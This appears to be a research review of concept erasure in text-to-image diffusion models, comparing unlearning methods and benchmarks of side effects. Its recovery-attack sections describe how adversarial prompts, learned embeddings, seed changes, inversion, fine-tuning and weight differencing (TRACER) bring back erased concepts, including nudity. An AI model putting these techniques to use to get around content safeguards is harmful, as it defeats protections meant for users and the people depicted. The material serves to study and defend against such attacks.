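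| Test | Unmodified | ESD | CRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen expressions for erased objects | 91.60 | 39.92 | 26.31 |
| Unseen neighbours of objects | 80.63 | 69.89 | 79.56 |
| Unseen expressions for erased characters | 30.13 | 7.73 | 7.46 |
| Unseen neighbours of characters | 86.75 | 71.16 | 80.25 |

For objects, CRCE improved both erasure and preservation. For characters, it preserved neighbouring concepts but was no better than ESD at erasing descriptions it hadn't trained on. Many of those descriptions hadn't worked well even before erasure, which left little room for improvement.

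Choosing the expressions by meaning seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the list with random points around the name's embedding, the model still produced the object for 62.40% of the unseen expressions. Distance in the embedding space is a poor guide to meaning, since "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "guide dog". But even an expression with the right meaning can erase other content. Erasing the Joker made the model unable to draw Batman, apparently because "Gotham City antagonist" was on the list and the model associates Gotham City with Batman.

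*CRCE* also warns that too many expressions and neighbours can interfere with each other. With ten of each per training step, the model still produced 54.20% of the unseen expressions, against 26.31% with five expressions and three neighbours. But the full results make this explanation doubtful. The figure was around 50% whenever there were as many expressions as neighbours, even with one of each, but only 33.26% with ten expressions and five neighbours. That pattern looks more like a quirk of the training setup than interference between many examples.

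*SAGE* (2025) is one of the methods that use adversarial training to widen the erasure target. Pham and colleagues say SAGE perturbs the prompt templates during fine-tuning. In their view, such methods resist recovery attacks better but often preserve other content less well, so they need extra components to balance the two.

Results for the same method can differ widely between studies, so it is hard to say which of these approaches is best. *CRCE* reports that erasing a character with UCE left only about 1% of its neighbours recognisable, while Pham and colleagues report a score of 94.78 for other characters after erasing Mario with the same method. Differences in settings can evidently affect results more than the choice between one keyword and many prompts, so comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

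These results are also limited by their base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. A method that works on it may do little on a newer design. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested UCE on Stable Diffusion 3 with seven kinds of harmful content. The average success rate was 41.2% with no protection and 48.6% with UCE. Widening the target is unlikely to help much when the edit itself has so little effect.

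## Recovery attacks on unlearned models

A model that no longer draws Mario when someone types his name may still draw him from some other input. How much of this capability a person can recover depends on what they can change. Users of a hosted service can change the prompt and sometimes upload a picture to edit. People who have downloaded the weights can also feed in a text embedding that no typed prompt would produce, choose the starting noise, interrupt the denoising or train the model further. Researchers call an attack white-box if it needs the unlearned model's own weights, and black-box if it doesn't.

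Lu and colleagues ran the widest range of tests to tell whether a model had lost a concept or was only avoiding it. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the seven, STEREO, searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them. The table gives the preprint's figures for the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

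| Method | Name | Attack prompt | Learned embedding | Extra noise | Started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
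| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The unmodified model scored 78% on the "started picture" test, so UCE's 71.2% with a learned embedding is close to full recovery. All seven methods look successful when tested only by typing the concept's name.

### Changing the wording

Automated searches for prompts that revive an erased concept date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers introduced P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. Unlike Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk needs the model's weights for its search. Lu and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk for the "attack prompt" column.

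*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested Ring-A-Bell on models that had unlearned everyday categories such as cats and trucks. It measured the share of images in which an object detector still found the erased category. The attack raised this share from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE. Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, averaged about 15% with or without the attack, but its results varied widely by category. With plain prompts, its model still drew a recognisable car in 51% of images but a bird in only 3%. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are harder to erase because they vary so much.

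For nudity, whether ESD or AP appears safer depends on which attack is used to test them. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found that Ring-A-Bell succeeded 45.7% of the time against ESD and 53.1% against AP. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76.4% of the time against ESD but only 21.7% against AP.

### Changing the text embedding

Textual inversion is a personalisation technique that learns an embedding from reference pictures, so that a user can generate images of their own dog, for example. An attacker can use it to search for an embedding that makes the unlearned model reproduce pictures of the erased concept. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the embedding need not match any word.

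The algebra of the edits predicts much of what Lu and colleagues found. UCE changes the output for an embedding only to the extent that the embedding overlaps with the erased name, so an unrestricted search of the embedding space should find a point with little overlap. ESD-x, which also changes only the cross-attention layers, did nearly as badly as UCE. ESD-u trains the other layers instead, and its recovery rate was less than half as high.

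RECE's results are harder to explain. It erases embeddings that its own search finds, and the audit in *Beyond Prompt Attacks* found that it performed similarly to fine-tuned models. In Lu and colleagues' tests, attack prompts brought the concept back in only 7.2% of images, but a learned embedding did so in 58.2%. RECE's search evidently left many usable embeddings unerased.

Learned embeddings are much less effective when the attacker can't access the unlearned model's weights. Weng and colleagues compared embeddings learned on the unlearned model with embeddings learned on the original Stable Diffusion and then transferred to the unlearned model.

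| Method | Plain prompt | Learned on the unlearned model | Transferred from the original | Transferred, after altering the reference pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 91.1% | 41.2% | 74.0% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 90.4% | 35.7% | 54.2% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 56.0% | 12.4% | Slightly above 12.4% |

Keeping the weights private gives an operator some protection by itself, though less than the first transfer test would suggest, because small changes to the reference pictures restored much of the attack's lost success against ESD and UCE. If the weights are open, an attacker can learn embeddings on the unlearned model itself, and the column for those embeddings shows that even Receler failed more than half the time.

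### Ordinary random noise

A concept can also return without an attack. Image generators start every picture from random noise, which users can change for the same prompt by changing a number called the seed. Benchmarks often use one fixed seed per prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran 200 prompts for nudity with 20 seeds each and counted an image as a failure if the Open-NSFW2 detector scored it above 0.5.

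They then looked only at prompts that had passed with the benchmark's own seed. With new seeds, nudity came back in 4% of images for ACE, 7% for ESD, 12% for Receler and 25% for both UCE and AP. For an older method, Forget-Me-Not, the figure was 55%. These are shares of images, and the risk for a user who keeps trying is higher. If a prompt has a 7% chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tries is

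$$1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 77\%$$

The real share of ESD's "safe" prompts that fail within 20 tries is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in some prompts.

Komaei Koma and colleagues call the apparent success with one seed a "safety illusion", which is right for individual prompts but not for a method's average. ESD failed on 14.0% of images with the fixed seed and 12.8% with 20 seeds, and the other methods' averages also barely changed. A single-seed benchmark can therefore estimate the overall failure rate quite well, but it can't show that any one prompt is safe.

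The choice of detector mattered more than the number of seeds. The next table uses the 20-seed images. Five students labelled the images for half of the prompts, and the two detectors scored all of them.

| Method | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| AP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
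| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

The human labels and the automated results give a similar ranking, and the paper describes them as closely aligned. But people flagged nudity in ESD's images almost twice as often as Open-NSFW2 did and more than four times as often as NudeNet, the detector that most unlearning papers use. The gaps are much smaller on the unmodified model. Unlearning seems to leave many images that people consider nude but detectors don't flag.

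Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the failures to the way unlearning methods sample noise. Training has to stop after relatively few steps to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and many of those steps go to starting noises that no longer produce the concept. Their remedy multiplies the unlearning loss for each starting noise $x_T$ by the weight

$$w(x_T) = \frac{A(x_T)}{Z}$$

where $A$ is a classifier's confidence that the picture grown from $x_T$ shows the concept, and $Z$ is the average of $A$ over the noises sampled. This concentrates training on the noises that still fail. By Open-NSFW2's count, failures fell from 510 to 201 of 4,000 images for ESD, from 491 to 60 for ACE, from 1,142 to 638 for AP and from 693 to 326 for Receler. The price was mainly computing time, which for ESD rose from about four and a half hours to seven and a half.

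### Steering the picture once it has started

The "extra noise" test by Lu and colleagues adds more randomness than usual at every denoising step, because a model that only steers away from a concept may then produce it again. They ran the test several times, and the rates in the table are based on the image closest to the concept. For UCE, the rate was 16.9% with a standard random sampler and 21.9% with the extra noise, so most of the effect came from ordinary randomness. For ESD-u, the extra noise roughly doubled the rate, from 13.0% to 27.7%.

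The paper also sketches a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a probability above zero. But the proof assumes that the model still carries a weak trace of the concept, which is what is in dispute, and "above zero" could mean one image in a trillion, so the measured rates are much better evidence.

The final version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained on half-finished images, pushes each denoising step towards the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. The test is demanding because the classifier supplies its own information about what the concept looks like.

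In the "started picture" test, the original model begins the image and the unlearned model finishes it. When the handover came a little later, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%, while gradient ascent's rose only from 1.1% to 3.2%. RECE's rate was already 36.5% at the earlier handover. The test is useful for diagnosis because it shows which methods leave intact the model's ability to complete a partly drawn object. It makes little sense as a practical attack, since anyone who has the original model can use it to draw the concept.

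Lu and colleagues also masked the middle of a real picture of the concept and had each model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the unlearned models' results, against 77.7% for the unmodified model, but it was given the whole picture, and the surroundings alone can make an object such as a French horn recognisable. CLIP scores for the filled part alone separate the methods better: 29.5 for the unmodified model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector model had resisted learned embeddings, but it could still complete a recognisable *Starry Night*.

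### Starting from noise that contains the picture

Image-editing tools often use inversion, which runs the denoising backwards from a finished picture to a noise pattern that would produce it. Weng and colleagues inverted pictures of erased categories and had the unlearned models denoise the resulting noise. With a blank prompt, the category reappeared in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.4% for Receler and 94.9% for UCE. Prompting with the category's name lowered the rates, presumably because the models had learned to steer away from that name, but they stayed above 50%.

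When the researchers used the original model for the inversion, the rate with a blank prompt fell to 57.3% for ESD and 79.0% for Receler but stayed at 95.2% for UCE. UCE edits only the matrices that process text, so with a blank prompt the edited model probably behaves almost exactly like the original.

Weng and colleagues treat inversion as the most severe weakness they found. It is a problem for a company that offers image editing, but it is weaker evidence of residual capability than removed content reappearing in response to a typed prompt. This is because the noise pattern obtained by inversion already encodes the picture, so even a model that had never seen an aeroplane might rebuild one from it.

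*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tries to deal with this objection. It proposes that a model which has really lost a concept should have no *likely* starting noise that leads to a good picture of it, and reports such noise across many methods and categories. For Gaussian noise, the likelihood depends only on the length of the vector:

$$\log p(x_T) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x_T\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

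This rules out noise patterns of a very unusual size, but not a pattern of normal size with a faint picture built into it, which a random draw would practically never produce. The experiment with ordinary seeds avoids this problem because nobody chose the noise.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE. It uses attention partway through denoising to find the regions linked to the erased concept, then replaces them with fresh noise. In the test with a blank prompt and inversion on the unlearned model, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. But IRECE is part of the generation software, not the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

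### Training the weights further

People who download a generator often fine-tune it on their own pictures. Weng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by George and others in which fine-tuning on a few samples revived erased concepts. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) test whether erasure is reversible by applying small updates to the weights, some of which reverse the direction of the erasure, and checking whether the concept returns.

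How to interpret such a result depends heavily on the new training data. The filtering experiments showed that a model trained without Sprigatito could learn to draw it from pictures of the character. So if a model can draw Mario again after training on pictures of him, it may have retained the information or learned it afresh, and only the amount of training needed helps tell which. If it can draw Mario again after training on landscapes, the information must have been in the weights.

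Fine-tuning an unlearned model on unrelated data can bring back the erased concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as a fundamental flaw of current methods and gives an example in which Van Gogh's style returns after such fine-tuning. It attributes the return to links in meaning between the erased concept and the concepts the developer kept. Earlier work on small networks had also suggested that training on concepts that share features with an erased one can rebuild it. A company that licenses an unlearned model and adapts it to its own product could therefore undo the unlearning without knowing it.

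The proposed defence collects concepts that look similar to the erased one and identifies which directions of weight change matter for them. It then stops later fine-tuning from moving the weights in those directions, whatever the new training data contains. But as described, the restriction applies to the fine-tuning process, so it would help a cooperative company but wouldn't stop a user who wants the concept back.

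### Reading the erased concepts from the weights

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows what was removed. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that the weights can reveal this, which a developer may want to keep secret after erasing several private individuals at their request.

When a developer erases one concept with UCE, every row of the change in the weights is a multiple of the same vector, which depends on the erased name's embedding and on the preserved concepts. Someone with the original and edited weights can subtract one from the other and look for the words that best account for the difference. TRACER, a tool by Deng and colleagues, extends this approach to methods without an exact formula by combining evidence from every layer that changed. It generates no images, takes seconds, and doesn't require knowing which unlearning method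 the developer used.

A result counted as correct only if TRACER named every erased concept and nothing else. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was correct for all the models in nearly every setting, including 20 concepts erased at once with UCE. Its lowest score there was 94%, for five concepts erased with ESD and for ten erased with ConceptPrune. It identified erased concepts just as readily in models protected by adversarial training, including AdvUnlearn and STEREO.

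Comparing the pictures made before and after unlearning worked much less well. When ESD had erased five concepts, this method found 16.2% of them, even though the researchers had supplied the number of erased concepts. Changes in the weights identify the target, at least when the developer specified it in words, but a changed picture doesn't, because unlearning also alters neighbouring concepts.

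TRACER needs the original weights and a list of candidate words that includes the erased ones, so it can't be used against a hosted service that never releases its model. For open-weight models built on a public base, both are easy to get. This is a particular problem for privacy because the original model can draw thousands of people, and TRACER identifies the few people the developer had a reason to remove.

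### Training against the attacks

The main reply to recovery attacks is to include them in the unlearning. In outline, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\,\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta',\, c_e + \delta)$$

Adversarial training for unlearning has an inner step that searches for a change $\delta$ to the prompt or its embedding that brings the concept back, and an outer step that trains the weights to resist that change. Receler does this with adversarial prompts and small modules added to the network. AdvUnlearn and RACE (both 2024) take the same approach, and the later STEREO separates the search from the erasing.

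Adversarially trained methods resist the kind of attack they train on. In the nudity tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 1.4% of the time against Receler and 45.7% against ESD, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 19.1% of the time against Receler and 76.4% against ESD. ACE, which changes the model's blank-prompt prediction instead of using adversarial training, resisted both attacks better than Receler, with Ring-A-Bell succeeding 0.2% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 2.8%.

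The protection carries over only partly to other kinds of attack. A learned embedding defeated Receler in 56.0% of images, and inversion defeated it in 94.4%. STEREO resisted learned embeddings and extra noise, but not attacks that started from a partly generated image. Its training covered text inputs, which such attacks bypass.

Some adversarial training methods damage a model's ability to draw unrelated concepts more than others. STEREO's model produced a recognisable image of an unrelated concept only 52.8% of the time, about the same as after gradient ascent and roughly 20 points below UCE, ESD and RECE. Some of its resistance to recovery attacks may come from being worse at drawing anything. Receler did less damage. After it erased one object, a classifier recognised the others in 72.5% of images, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified model and 70.7% for ESD, and training took only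 a few minutes longer than ESD's. In tests by Pham and colleagues, AdvUnlearn preserved other objects poorly unless they also widened its prompts.

Adversarial training may also limit how many concepts a developer can remove. Deng and colleagues tested each method only up to the number of concepts it could erase without breaking down. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, that limit was 20 for UCE, three for STEREO and one for AdvUnlearn.

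### Transformer-based generators

The studies by Lu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4. There is less evidence on transformer-based generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and most of it concerns ordinary prompts, where unlearning already does badly.

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran their 20-seed nudity test on FLUX.1 [dev]. The original model failed on 38.9% of images. EraseAnything, a method designed for such models, reduced this to 25.1%, or 17.6% with the training weighted towards the troublesome noises. EraseAnything alone removed about a third of the failures, whereas ESD had removed 85% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3, DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization) still failed on 31.1% of images, or 23.5% with the weighting. The methods differ, so the architecture may not be the cause, but erased content can clearly return under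 random noise in newer designs too.

TRACER correctly identified the concepts erased from every FLUX.1 model that Deng and colleagues tested and from nearly all the Stable Diffusion 3 models. It also worked on two video generators. In the same study, UCE could erase 20 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only five from Stable Diffusion 3 before the results became unstable.

These studies do not show how well learned embeddings or inversion would work on an unlearned Flux model. An attacker may not need either as long as a plain request succeeds a quarter of the time.

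### Why surviving an attack doesn't prove removal

Let $r(u)$ be the probability that the model produces the concept from input $u$, where an input can include an embedding, a noise pattern or a partial picture. A test can only show that

$$\max_{u\,\in\,\text{tried}} r(u) \;\le\; \max_{u\,\in\,\text{all}} r(u)$$

A successful attack raises the lower bound on how much of a removed concept the model can still produce, but a failed attack means only that this search didn't find a better input. Lu and colleagues give an example in which a learned embedding and an attack prompt both failed to bring back churches, but adding extra noise with the same prompt and seed succeeded.

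An attack can be a weaker test than ordinary prompts. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against ACE in 0.2% of images, but Open-NSFW2 found nudity in 12.3% of the images that ACE's model made from ordinary prompts. For Receler, the figures were 1.4% and 17.3%. A developer who reported only the attack results would make both models look far safer than they are. It also matters whether the defender had already seen the attack, because a method trained on adversarial prompts ought to withstand similar prompts whether or not it has removed anything else.

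A successful recovery attack does not always show that the model retained the concept. Inversion, masked pictures and further training on the concept all supply some of the information that unlearning was meant to remove, so a high recovery rate may partly reflect what the attack added. Running the same attack on a model trained without the concept would show how much the attack adds. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues included such a model in their comparisons.

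## Benchmarks of damage to unrelated content

Recovery attacks show what unlearning failed to remove. Unlearning can also remove too much, and this damage may not show up in average scores on everyday captions because few of those captions mention anything close to the erased concept.

### Why averages hide the damage

Suppose a developer erases cats, and the CLIP score on captions about other felines falls from 31 to 21 while all other captions keep a score of 31. If a share $f$ of the captions are about other felines, the average falls by $10f$. If one caption in a hundred is about other felines, the average falls from 31 to 30.9, a drop too small to notice.

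*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) measures damage to similar objects separately from damage to random ones. The benchmark covers 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects. For each erased object, it tests 15 random objects and the five most similar according to ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier did not detect the erased object, then the percentage in which it detected the objects that should have stayed. MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines closed-form edits like UCE's with a small trained module for each erased concept.

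| Method | Erased, by name | Erased, long description | Random objects | Similar objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 16.5 | 21.2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 45.0 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 34.6 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 34.8 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 43.9 |

ESD improved FID by eight points, but the model could no longer generate a fifth of the objects similar to the erased content. Although MACE did better than ESD on all four measures of erasure and preservation, a developer who chose by FID would pick ESD.

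ESD lowered FID from 130.0 to 84.2 when it erased celebrities. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues calculated FID by comparing all the generated images, including those made from prompts for the erased concept, with everyday photographs. If a model answers a request for an erased celebrity with a street scene instead of a portrait, its images become more like those photographs, which lowers FID.

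The models may also have run under different conditions. UCE's models took about 15 seconds to generate each object image, compared with 2.5 for the original. UCE only changes the values of existing weights, so it shouldn't slow generation. If the software or settings differed, FID could have changed for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

### Four kinds of neighbour

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts grouped by how they relate to an erased concept. Some look like the erased concept (a tiger and a cat), some are artists with a similar style (Cézanne and Van Gogh), some belong to the same category (a guppy and a goldfish), and some often appear with it in speech (a key and a lock). A language model proposed the objects, and people removed those that image generators couldn't draw reliably.

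The researchers applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated ten images from each of at least ten prompts per concept. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified as showing the concept. The first three columns come from the test of lookalikes. "Other names" includes synonyms and specific kinds, such as "kitten".

| Method | Erased object | Its other names | Lookalikes | Similar artists | Paired objects |
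|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

Imitations of artists were damaged most. After Receler erased one painter, the model's imitations of similar painters were recognisable only a third as often as before. Receler also did the most damage to neighbouring concepts within the same category, whose score fell from 92.1% to 36.7%.

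EraseBench combines the results into one score, the harmonic mean of three percentages:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100-T}+\frac{1}{100-N}+\frac{1}{S}}$$

Here $T$ is the figure for the erased concept, $N$ the figure for its other names and $S$ the figure for its neighbours. Two of the three terms measure erasure, so Receler comes first for lookalikes with 77.6 and UCE last with 49.3, although UCE did by far the least damage to the lookalikes. $S$ alone is more useful to a developer who cares mainly about preservation.

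Even $S$ can miss damage, because a tiger with a misplaced leg is still recognisable as a tiger. Amara and colleagues therefore scored visible flaws with a second model, trained on people's ratings of generated images. Higher scores mean fewer flaws. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related animals from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn, so UCE had no advantage on this measure.

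Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that editing should have left intact. Each pair had one picture from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. The participants preferred the original model's pictures for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. Their preference was weaker when they judged which picture fitted the label better, which is consistent with the CLIP results, where most neighbouring concepts remained recognisable after editing with UCE.

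### Erasing "cat"

If a developer erases "cat", kittens, tabbies and British shorthairs should also disappear, since they are all cats. Lynxes, tigers and panthers should remain, as should unrelated things such as hot-air balloons and houses. EraseBench reports the following percentages of recognisable images.

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
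| Unmodified | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 18 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 19 | 37 | 74 | 99 | 77 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |

Balloons and houses stayed at 100% for every method, so a test on unrelated objects would have found no damage. Receler came closest to removing every domestic cat, but it also removed most wild cats. ESD and MACE barely affected tigers but removed about half of the panthers.

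AdvUnlearn did better than UCE on cats and on all three wild species. But its model still drew a kitten in 87% of images, so a user could get a young cat by changing one word in the prompt. Targeting the concept by name again left another way to generate it, even with adversarial training.

The average for neighbours can be misleading, so a developer has to check the particular neighbours that matter. UCE did the least damage to lookalikes overall, but after it erased "goat", the share of recognisable sheep fell from 99% to 37%. AdvUnlearn kept sheep at 95%, but the share of recognisable ibexes, a kind of wild goat, fell from 46% to 14%.

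Users can try to limit damage to neighbouring concepts by listing which ones to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added wild cats to this list one at a time, the wild cats partly recovered, with some distortions remaining, but the domestic cat gradually came back too. This result was expected from the toy example with Mario and Luigi, because protecting a close neighbour also protects whatever it shares with the target. Unrelated entries on the list, such as "house" and "boat", did not prevent the distortions.

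Testing is also harder when an unlearning method uses a list of concepts to preserve, because it may protect only those concepts. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) argues that researchers should also test concepts that played no part in the unlearning.

Amara and colleagues found that erasing a concept together with its other names, rather than its main name alone, improved the average score for visible flaws in lookalikes from 71.9 to 78.3. Adding unrelated concepts to the target gave 71.4. The improvement from including other names supports the finding by Pham and colleagues that several prompts for one concept can do less damage than a single keyword.

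### Categories, members and attributes

Concepts also form a hierarchy, in which a red car is a car and a car is a vehicle. Saha, Saha and colleagues built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) around such relationships in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025). They described 79 everyday objects from 11 categories with every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, any of which could be left out. That gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ prompts per object, or 5,056 in all, and they generated four images from each prompt.

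The comparison covered six methods, including SPM, which adds a small trained module to the network. The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIP as the judge. Three vision-language models gave similar figures. For the last column, each prompt asked for two objects. When the prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, for example, the judge checked whether the plant was blue.

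| Method | Erased concept and its variants | Everything else | Attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. Models edited to erase "blue couch", for example, also failed to draw a blue chair. Erasure was also weaker for variants further from the target. Models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird".

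SEE found much more damage than EMMA did with the same methods and the same 79 objects. After UCE, the model still drew 93.4% of random objects and 86.0% of similar ones in EMMA, but only 66.9% of preserved concepts in SEE. SEE's prompts are more detailed, but the unmodified model scored above 90% on both benchmarks, so the difficulty of the prompts alone can't explain the gap. Unlearning may do more harm when a prompt also specifies a colour or material, or the two papers may have used different settings.

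In another test, Saha and colleagues erased the name of a whole category and then prompted for its members. Erasing "vehicle" with UCE lowered the share of images showing a vehicle only from 95.7% to 94.2%. In seven of the 11 categories, prompts for members succeeded more than 80% of the time, whichever erasure method was used. Even in the two categories where erasure worked best, kitchen items and indoor objects, they succeeded 57–66% of the time. A blocklist containing only "vehicle" has the same flaw because it doesn't block "car".

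The developer could list the members and variants instead, but erasing them all at once can fail. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 more specific descriptions of a couch this way, the edited models still drew couches. Erasing the descriptions one after another worked better. However, *TILDE* (2026) points to evidence that mapping each concept to a fixed, crude substitute can cause a severe loss of other content as deletion requests accumulate.

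Misplaced attributes are a different kind of damage, because the other object is still there but looks wrong. The unmodified model already made such mistakes, like turning the plant blue, in 35% of images, and unlearning raised this by 17 to 26 percentage points. Attention maps suggest how this happens. In one example, with a bird beside a bench, the word "wooden" originally affected the part of the picture containing the bench. After unlearning erased "bench", "wooden" affected the bird instead, and the model drew a wooden bird.

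### Removing nudity and violence

At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 ways of suppressing nudity, violence and horror in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They defined the erasure proportion (EP) as the fraction of unsafe images that a method eliminates:

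$$\mathrm{EP} = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{edited}}}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

To measure excessive erasure, they calculated EP separately for breasts, buttocks and genitals and for less sensitive body parts, such as feet, armpits and bellies. The difference is the genital ratio difference, or GRD:

$$\mathrm{GRD} = \mathrm{EP}_{\text{genital}} - \mathrm{EP}_{\text{other}}$$

A high GRD means the method mainly affected the parts it was meant to remove. The best score was 12.0 percentage points, for the mildest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers each image away from a list of unsafe concepts without changing the model's weights. ESD-x scored 10.3 and AdvUnlearn 10.1, but ESD-u scored −0.3 and SalUn −6.4. SalUn learns from unsafe pictures, and Chen and colleagues think it came to associate the whole human body with nudity.

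A GRD score at or near zero is hard to interpret. A method scores zero if it removes nothing or if it removes every body part. A method that dresses people may also score close to zero, because clothes cover bellies and armpits too, even though the pictures may be exactly what the developer wanted. SalUn's negative score is more informative, because it means that SalUn removed a larger share of the harmless parts than of the sensitive ones.

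*Beyond Text Prompts* warns that a method that defines its target with reference images may also suppress unrelated concepts that share the target's shape or pose.

Chen and colleagues also tested general image quality on 10,000 everyday captions after targeting all three themes together. A few of the methods had very different combinations of erasure and quality.

| Method | Unsafe images eliminated | FID | CLIP score |
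|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.8 | 24.7 |
| SLD, medium | 58.4% | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| SLD, strong | 80.2% | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| SLD, maximum | 91.8% | 33.4 | 23.8 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.2 | 16.4 |

ESD-u had the best FID of all 13 methods, but it removed almost nothing in this setup. When it targeted nudity alone, it eliminated 64–72% of the nude images on the I2P prompts, depending on the keywords.

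When MACE erased one theme at a time, using 200 images, its FID was 21.2 for nudity, 17.5 for violence and 20.2 for horror. Erasing all three together raised the FID to 51.2. A developer therefore can't estimate the damage from erasing a long list of targets by testing each target separately.

### Does stronger erasure always do more damage?

Increasing a method's strength usually does more damage to unrelated content. SLD eliminated more unsafe images at each higher setting, while its FID and CLIP score got worse.

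In some comparisons, methods that erase a concept more thoroughly also do more damage to other content. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports averages over five erased concepts. STEREO, which uses adversarial training, scored 99.8 for erasure but 18.0 for preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85.1 for preserving neighbours, but indirect prompts brought back the target at a rate of 24.5, compared with 3.5 for STEREO. In EMMA, Concept Ablation preserved objects almost perfectly because it hardly erased anything.

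The paper argues that entanglement between related concepts is inevitable. Text encoders often treat a prompt as a loose collection of words, and related concepts appear in similar contexts, such as a horse or a donkey in a field. This makes some damage likely, but some methods may still do more damage than necessary for the amount they erase.

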